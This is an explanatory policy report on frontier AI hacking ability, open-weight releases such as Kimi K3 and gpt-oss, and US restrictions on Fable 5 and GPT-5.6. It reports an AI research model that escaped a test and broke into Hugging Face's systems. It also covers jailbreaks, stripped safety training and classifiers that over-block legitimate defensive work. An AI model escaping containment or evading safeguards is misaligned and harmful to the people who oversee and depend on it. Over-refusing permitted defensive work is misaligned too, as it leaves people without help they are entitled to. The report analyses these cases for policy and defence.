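In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI, its nearest rival, seems to have needed less time. In early August, four months after Glasswing began, OpenAI delayed its Astra model because the model had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already offering to defenders that month, completed a 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. About four months is therefore a sensible upper estimate of Anthropic's exclusive lead, although these results don't establish exactly when OpenAI matched Mythos Preview, and "critical" is a level on OpenAI's own scale.

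Defenders had longer than that, because OpenAI restricted its strongest cyber abilities too. On October 21, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still described a "defender's window" before such abilities became widely available. By that measure, the head start had lasted more than six months and had not ended. But it depended on every frontier developer choosing restraint and on nobody stealing or publishing a comparable model.

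A head start protects people only if patches reach their machines before attackers get the same ability. Large companies that could patch their own products used the time well. But on November 2, Anthropic's dashboard still showed 4,458 reported open-source flaws with no known patch, almost three times as many as in May.

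## Open-weight models: releases that cannot be recalled

A head start for defenders lasts only until someone publishes a comparable model. On July 27, 2026, less than four months after Project Glasswing began, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, its most capable model, for anyone to download. American companies publish weights too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025. Neither company can recall its model, though the two releases differ in almost every other way.

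### gpt-oss and Kimi K3

OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes on the day it announced them. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), the larger runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes of memory. A small business or a criminal can therefore run either one.

Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen examples) to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, as a malicious user might. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger version came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI released the model after concluding that doing so might somewhat increase the danger.

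The decision rested on marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with what people can already get. This measure is sensible for one release but works badly over a series. Each developer can point to the previous model and say that its own adds little risk, and after ten such releases the public has a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start.

Moonshot began offering K3 to customers on its own servers on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run it. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the document that accompanies the weights, compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on dozens of tests of ability. It reports no tests of misuse or of how the model behaves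 after someone alters it.

Two governments did some of that work while K3 was still only on Moonshot's servers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a small set of hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. In one, the model had to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing, which K3 did in none of the 41 tasks and the best American models did in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been the strongest open-weight model until then. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. No defenders were watching the simulated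 network, so this is evidence of little more than K3's ability to break into small, badly protected systems once it has a way in.

### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can monitor, correct or withdraw it after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people download more than three million times a month. If somebody found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone use it.

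The developer also loses control over the safeguards. Anyone who runs the weights can leave out the filters that a company places around a model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests lasts a little longer, but more training can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers spent under $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. Sometimes retraining isn't necessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times and it complied.

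People also damage safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and that a flaw in a popular open model spreads to everything people build on it. The developer has no way to find all the modified copies or learn which of them a criminal used.

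A licence doesn't replace these controls, because it deters only people who fear being sued. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Open weights have already caused some harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

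Hosted models can be jailbroken too, but a company can respond to a jailbreak when it hosts the model.

### What other people gain

The best recent argument for open weights comes from a break-in at Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the world's open models. In July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of its systems. The agent was an internal OpenAI research model that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but the records contained real attack commands, so the models' safeguards treated them as an attack and blocked the requests. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company.

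Commey interprets the incident cautiously. Nobody compared several models on the same analysis, and Hugging Face hasn't named the models that refused. The company recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having an open-weight model in reserve. Still, in this case safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked the victim's defensive work, and a model with fewer safeguards was useful.

Privacy and local control matter outside emergencies as well. A hospital that runs its own model does not have to send patient records to anyone. No supplier can change or discontinue that model, and no foreign government can order a supplier to cut the hospital off. Such an order is no longer a remote worry, since the US government suspended access to Mythos 5 in June. Researchers can also examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires, and check a developer's statements about its model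 without asking permission.

Competition is the benefit most people have noticed. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* summarizes a report in which Mozilla found that GPT-4-level performance cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and $0.40 in 2026. Mozilla credits open models with much of the drop, but it also campaigns for them, and cheaper chips and better software must account for part of the drop.

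Open weights bear on democratic strength because they spread the ability to use and criticize AI beyond a few companies. After K3 appeared, the White House hinted that it might ban American firms from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of that week, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Many signatories make money from open models (Nvidia sells the chips that run them). On the other side, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

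Moonshot probably also had practical reasons for publishing K3's weights. It stopped taking new subscribers within days of the launch because it had run out of computing capacity, and publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers it couldn't.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measures the gap in days, counting from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open release on a fixed index of ability. K3 was 95 days behind by this measure, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives 64 days for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 further and is the same size, according to *JFinBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge. On December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro stood at 337 on Raschka's index and Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, at 368.

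The gap has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and most releases fall between two and six months. Raschka leaves out models that companies restrict to selected users, so the gap to the strongest existing models is larger.

The gap seems to be longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models of similar skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that these figures did not predict how soon open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. K3 failed to run its own code in any of the 41 Chrome tasks, which suggests that open models had not matched that jump by July.

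The cost of running a model matters as well as its skill. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with the older Opus models, so they may not need the best model.

These figures describe what people can download, which they may not be able to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla considers K3 open but not runnable by most people who have it. A small clinic or a lone scammer would have to rent K3 from a hosting company, which could choose to watch for abuse as a closed developer does. A hostile state can run K3 in private. Of the two models, individuals can run only the much weaker gpt-oss without anyone watching.

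### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey's paper contains a mathematical model of this choice. A laboratory has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defense, and three groups want it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds the model: they can steal the weights, copy the model through distillation, build their own or wait for a foreign release. Distributed defenders are the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect software, and they have fewer of these options. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. The laboratory has four policies:

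- controlled access, in which it hosts the model or admits only approved users
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions.

Under controlled access, each group waits a random time *T* for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that a group still waiting has the same chance of finding one in the next week, however long it has already waited. *T* therefore follows an exponential distribution with rate *λ*, and the average wait is 1/*λ*. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

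To compare the groups, add up the time each one spends with the capability, counting later time for less. A moment *t* years away counts exp(−*ρt*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e* raised to the power *x* and *ρ* is the discount rate. A group that finds a substitute at time *T* has it from then on, which adds up to exp(−*ρT*)/*ρ*. The average of exp(−*ρT*) over all possible waits is *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*), so the group's expected access is

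*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

The fraction *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) equals 1 − *ρ*/(*λ* + *ρ*), so it always rises when *λ* rises. Under restriction, adversaries therefore get more access than defenders if and only if their rate *λ* is higher, regardless of the model's other features.

At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, immediate release would give adversaries and defenders 2.86 discounted years of access each. Restriction reduces this to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Adversaries therefore lose 0.77 years and defenders lose 0.95, a difference of about two months.

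A government might prefer to ask who would gain most by a particular date. After *t* years under restriction, a group still has no substitute with probability exp(−*λt*), and this is the only case in which release would have given it anything new. If the model is equally useful to everyone, the results after one year are these:

| Group | Has a substitute anyway | Gains from immediate release |
|---|---|---|
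| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0 | close to 1 |

The first two rows are a fair argument for release, but the third is an argument against it, because casual attackers would have had almost nothing without release. Which matters more depends on how many casual attackers there are and how much damage each can do, and the waiting times don't measure either.

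Defenders' lead over sophisticated adversaries is also fragile. It disappears if the model is about 1.3 times as useful for attack as for defense, and it reverses if defenders, rather than adversaries, find substitutes quickly. With substitution rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders.

Commey treats the waits of adversaries and defenders as independent, but a rival's open release can give both groups a substitute on the same day, as the publication of K3 did. Such releases raise both rates together and shrink the difference between them. The argument that restriction favors adversaries is therefore strongest for routes that defenders don't have, such as theft, and for models so large that only a wealthy organization can run them.

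### The odds of a useful head start

A defender-first window helps only if the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose they deploy at rate *μ*, adversaries find substitutes at rate *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years. The chance that defenders finish around time *t* is *μ* exp(−*μt*), and the chance that adversaries still have nothing by then is exp(−*λt*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

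*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The fraction on the left is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit, and the bracket is the chance that somebody wins before the window closes. If *μ* = 2 a year (deployment takes six months on average), *λ* = 0.95 and the window is six months, *P* is 0.68 × 0.77, or about 0.52.

| Deployment rate | Six-month window | One-year window | No limit |
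|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 2 a year | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 4 a year | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Starting from 0.52, doubling the window adds 0.12 and doubling the speed of deployment adds 0.22. Funding maintainers may therefore improve security more than extra months of secrecy. In Glasswing's open-source record, maintainers had patched at most 39 percent of the earliest reports after more than five months. That fits a rate of about 1 a year better than 2, which puts the odds for a six-month window near one in three. Companies that repair their own products are faster.

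Even these odds are generous, since the formula assumes that the selected defenders never leak the model, their repairs are always sound, and everybody installs them at once. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how installation can fail. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. Because a fix reveals where the flaw was, defenders who publish repairs quickly but install them slowly can leave people worse off for a few weeks.

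### Why each policy can win

To rank the four policies, Commey also counts what the waiting times leave out: the benefits of wide access, the damage from opportunistic misuse, the share of that misuse that safeguards deter, the inconvenience safeguards cause honest users, and a one-time penalty for an irreversible release.

Minimally restricted weights are best when there is little casual misuse, because safeguards then have little to deter and still get in the way. With moderate misuse, safeguarded weights are better, because although sophisticated users will strip the safeguards, many casual ones won't bother. With more misuse, it is better to delay the release and give defenders the model first. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

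At the paper's central values, the defender-first window narrowly beats safeguarded weights. The best window at those values is 1.72 years, but that is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it shouldn't be taken as advice. Commey then tried 2,048 other combinations of values. Safeguarded weights won in 43.6 percent of them, the window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These shares shouldn't be read as probabilities. When Commey narrowed the ranges of the inputs, the share for controlled access fell to 7.7 percent, and when he widened them it rose to 32.3 percent.

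The model can't settle the argument because nobody has measured its inputs, but it can help find weak reasoning on both sides. Someone who argues that withholding an AI model gains time should be able to say whom it delays and what defenders will finish in the meantime. If the argument is that open weights empower defenders, its supporters should explain why defenders will use them sooner than attackers do. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding does nothing about that state, and the case for withholding has to rest on the risk from casual attackers and rare disasters.

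Commey also includes some of the political harms of control, namely surveillance by the provider, unfair refusals and political capture, only as unmeasured parts of broader terms. Developers also have a commercial interest in how they release a model. Restricting access protects subscription revenue whether or not it protects anyone else, and an open release can win a company market share while misuse harms other people.

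### Middle courses

Toh and Jain propose replacing the choice between open and closed with three tiers, based on what a model can do, how independently it acts, where people use it, and how safe it has proved. A model would go in the highest tier that any of these criteria indicates. Models for learning would be open to all, anonymously if people wish. Models for research would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as the models become more capable, and approved users could download the weights of some of them. Frontier models would never be downloadable. An independent body, rather than the developer, would set the tiers.

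Gated downloads are the weakest part of this for a dangerous model, because a gate controls only the first copy. If each recipient has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent with 50 recipients, and with 1,000 a leak is almost certain. A gated download with thousands of approved users is effectively a delayed open release. Gated downloads make more sense for a handful of organizations with an urgent need. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model on their own machines for emergencies, or that providers offer identified responders a logged emergency mode. Either measure might have helped Hugging Face.

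Tiered access through hosted models holds up better because the provider keeps its controls, but the tiers are hard to keep up to date. K3 would belong in the top tier, yet Moonshot published it. Once a model like that is public, an identity check on a closed model of the same strength mostly inconveniences people who obey rules, which is the asymmetry that worries Commey. Regulators would need to relax the tiers as substitutes spread, but a regulator that does so will be blamed for the next attack. Tiered access would also harm civil liberties, because everyone who does serious research with AI would leave a record of it.

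Tests of whether safeguards survive alteration would be easier to adopt, because a developer can run them alone before it publishes anything, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the tests can't show that one is permanent. They can measure how hard a safeguard is to undo, which depends on the attacker. Zhang therefore wants developers to state in advance which attacker they have in mind, including that attacker's skills, money and available time. For example, a safeguard that holds for a day against one student with $200 may not last a month against a state laboratory.

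Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter limits for open weights than for hosted models, because no later safeguard will catch a mistake. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, helped write their framework. However, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 a few months behind its American rivals in capability and far behind them in safety.

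Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked in some biology experiments, but not when OpenAI tried a version of it on gpt-oss. This approach is less promising for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

The remaining option is staged opening, in which a developer first offers the model on its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. This gives outside testers time to work and keeps most of the benefits of openness for models that pass. Commey would make each step depend on work that defenders have finished, such as tested patches, rather than on a date. Staged opening is the most convincing of the middle options, provided that a bad result can stop the release.

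Moonshot released K3 in stages, but without that condition. For eleven days, outsiders could use the model but not inspect or alter it. On the seventh day, UK AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive hacking in their tests. Moonshot published the weights four days later, on the date it had announced at launch.

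## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: releases restricted by the US government

The American testers who examined Kimi K3 in July 2026 could report their findings but not delay its release. The Commerce Department, where they work, has more power over American companies. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Later that month OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved. Both restrictions came just after the President set up a system for reviewing frontier models that was supposed to be voluntary, and both ended within three weeks.

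### Voluntary testing and Executive Order 14409

On May 5, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, developers let the center evaluate models before release. They often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model itself can do. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified settings. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", and NIST mentions no power to delay a release.

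President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. An unsigned draft had asked developers to submit models 90 days ahead; the final order cut this to 30 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

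The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Several agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and set a threshold. The NSA director, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials, decides whether to designate a model above the threshold a "covered frontier model". The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the head of NIST, even though CAISI, which is part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations.

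Under the order, once the NSA director has designated a model, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no length for the partners' early access, so a model could reach the public much later than day 30, though news reports generally described the 30 days as a month before public release.

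The order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a license requirement under export law. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court.

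### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | Commerce issues its export-control directive, and Anthropic suspends both models worldwide |
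| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to users around the world |

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) filed in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government in the United States. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they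 logged in.

By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Businesses had a harder problem than individuals because many had connected Fable 5 to their own software, and some systems switched to the newest Claude model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told companies to trace every tool that might call either model, directly or through another supplier. If access returned with conditions, they might also have to find out which of their staff were foreign nationals. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had an alternative.

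### How dangerous was the bypass?

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Most public knowledge of the government's concern comes from Anthropic, because the letter gave no details and officials initially described the evidence to the company only orally.

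Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. When it later tested this, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could write the same demonstration. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer knows how to prevent every narrow jailbreak.

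The government had a reasonable case for acting before it investigated. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 differs from it only in its safeguards. Outsiders got past those safeguards within three days of the launch. Nobody could be certain that Friday evening how much further the technique would go, and real attacks over the weekend might have done more damage than losing access to the model.

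That argument supports a suspension, but it only weakly supports one limited to foreigners. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept access under the directive if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. The directive also couldn't keep anyone abroad from using Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Commerce seems to have banned foreigners because export law was the tool it had. The R Street Institute, an American policy organization that favors limited government, objected to the use of export controls, arguing that they work only where there are physical chokepoints and inspectors can track goods by serial number.

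Anthropic worked with the government on a repair, a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The company also made four commitments when it announced the models' return:

- to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them
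- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show it threat reports before publication
- to set up teams and provide computing power for joint research
- to work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

It isn't clear whether Commerce demanded these commitments or Anthropic volunteered them. Either way, by the end of June the government had promises of more access and help than its executive order had asked of anyone. Some of these commitments could improve security considerably. Testing the safeguards together with the model is especially useful, because the June dispute was about the safeguards rather than what the model could do without them.

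### What a wider safety margin costs

Fable 5's main protections against hacking requests include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers they classify as harmful. Many requests are ambiguous, since a defender looking for flaws in a program may ask for exactly what an attacker would. A classifier that blocks only obvious attacks will miss disguised ones, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

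In a hypothetical example, users send 100,000 requests about security, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Widening the margin lets it block 99 of the harmful requests, but it also blocks 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 99 |
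| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 999 | 4,995 |

The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests and 3,996 more harmless ones, or 444 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That is worthwhile if the harmful request would have helped someone shut down a power station, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from another model, because then only the defenders lose anything.

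A wide safety margin also weakens jailbreaks. A trick that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only requests that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution, while dangerous requests stay blocked. Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in this category. Its new classifier widened the margin again, and the company admits that the new classifier interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

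When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, which makes false alarms less annoying. But Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so the fix may have done more to change which model answers such requests than to limit what users can learn. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which reduces their privacy and, the company says, has hurt it with customers.

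### Scoring a jailbreak

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic has proposed four criteria and is drafting a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The published facts are enough to give the Amazon finding a rough score.

| Criterion | What makes the score high | The Amazon finding |
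|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives users abilities well beyond existing tools | Low, since other models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different offensive tasks | Probably low, though Anthropic has published no test across other tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes little skill and few attempts | Unknown |
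| Discoverability | The technique is widely known and easy to find | Low at first, then somewhat higher |

The technique became easier to discover partly because Anthropic outlined it in its public statement on June 12. A company defending itself against a recall has good reason to explain why the finding is harmless, and that can mean telling people roughly how to reproduce it.

The overall score is low, mainly because the capability gain was close to zero. Other evidence from the government could change the score, but only if it showed that Fable 5 did something under the jailbreak that weaker models could not. It would be useful to have this test in place before the next dispute.

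However, capability gain has the same weakness as marginal risk, since a jailbreak counts as less severe each time somebody releases a stronger model. The criteria also measure one technique at a time, but a government deciding whether to suspend a model wants to know what a minor bypass reveals about the rest of the safeguards and whether worse bypasses are likely to follow. Anthropic designed the scale to guide developers' responses and hasn't proposed a score at which a government should intervene. The companies doing the scoring would also be judging products that they or their partners sell.

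### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners that officials had vetted. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers first and to the public on July 9, so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

Court documents partly show how officials approved customers. In October the government listed 28 records, dated from June 25 to September 17, in which it had told AI laboratories which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report on the documents by the blog Bot Mutiny, doesn't link particular records to particular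 models, but developers appear to have proposed customers and the White House to have cleared them. Officials were doing this five weeks before they finished the framework meant to set the procedure.

OpenAI's route disrupted customers much less. A hospital waiting two weeks for a new model still has its old one and hasn't changed any software yet, while one that loses a model three days after adopting it may have to repair its systems over a weekend. This suggests that a government that wants to examine a model should do so before release whenever it can.

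OpenAI's consent is hard to interpret because, two weeks earlier, the government had forced the company's closest rival to withdraw a flagship product in an evening. OpenAI had been vetting users of its cyber models since February, so it may have thought a limited release was sensible. It may also have concluded that refusing was too risky. Even a formally voluntary arrangement can put pressure on companies when they all know what happened to the last one that released a model without it.

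### Seven pages that stayed secret

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but refused to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

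Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who attended briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the government's 30 days, officials from several agencies review the model, which has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models rather than early versions. This makes the tests more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves less time to fix a serious problem.

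The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This gap is strange because an American company could avoid the review by releasing its model openly, which cannot be undone. The exemption does protect openness and small developers, and no American framework could have bound Moonshot. But a government worried about misuse would want to review an open model before release more than a closed one.

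The White House also previewed the framework only to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organizations on the left and right asking the administration to publish the framework. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the meetings, and the signatories argued that secrecy entrenched the largest laboratories. A start-up that doesn't know the rules can't plan a release around them or tell investors how long a review might take.

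The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Five days later, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had released 132 pages of records in response to Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Officials had blacked out nearly everything except a few names.

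On October 30 the government identified the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31, and withheld all of it. Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework. The government pointed to one record, a draft of an executive order from May, and withheld that too. It argued, among other grounds, that disclosing the records could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the official's relaxed description in August. As of November 6, the framework was still secret and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds.

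Some secrecy is justified. Developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and thieves could use a list of trusted partners to find companies that have a powerful model with fewer safeguards. Neither concern justifies withholding how a review begins and ends, what qualifies a company as a trusted partner, or how a company can challenge a decision. The administration has been more open about the separate accord that AI companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the accord's deadlines, including December 31 for hiring outside auditors and January 31, 2027, for a board committee to review compliance.

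The review also affects allies. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An American official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. AISI had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, but Anthropic did not give the institute the later Mythos 5.1. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the policy hasn't excluded it completely. Losing British tests would also hurt American customers, because Britain's institute is far larger and more powerful than CAISI, according to Sanger (2026) in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*.

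### Law, reasons, fairness, appeal and speed

Commerce cited two legal authorities in its letter to Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce tell a company that specific exports need a license. Lawyers call such notices "is-informed" letters. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to American companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a website on national security law. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

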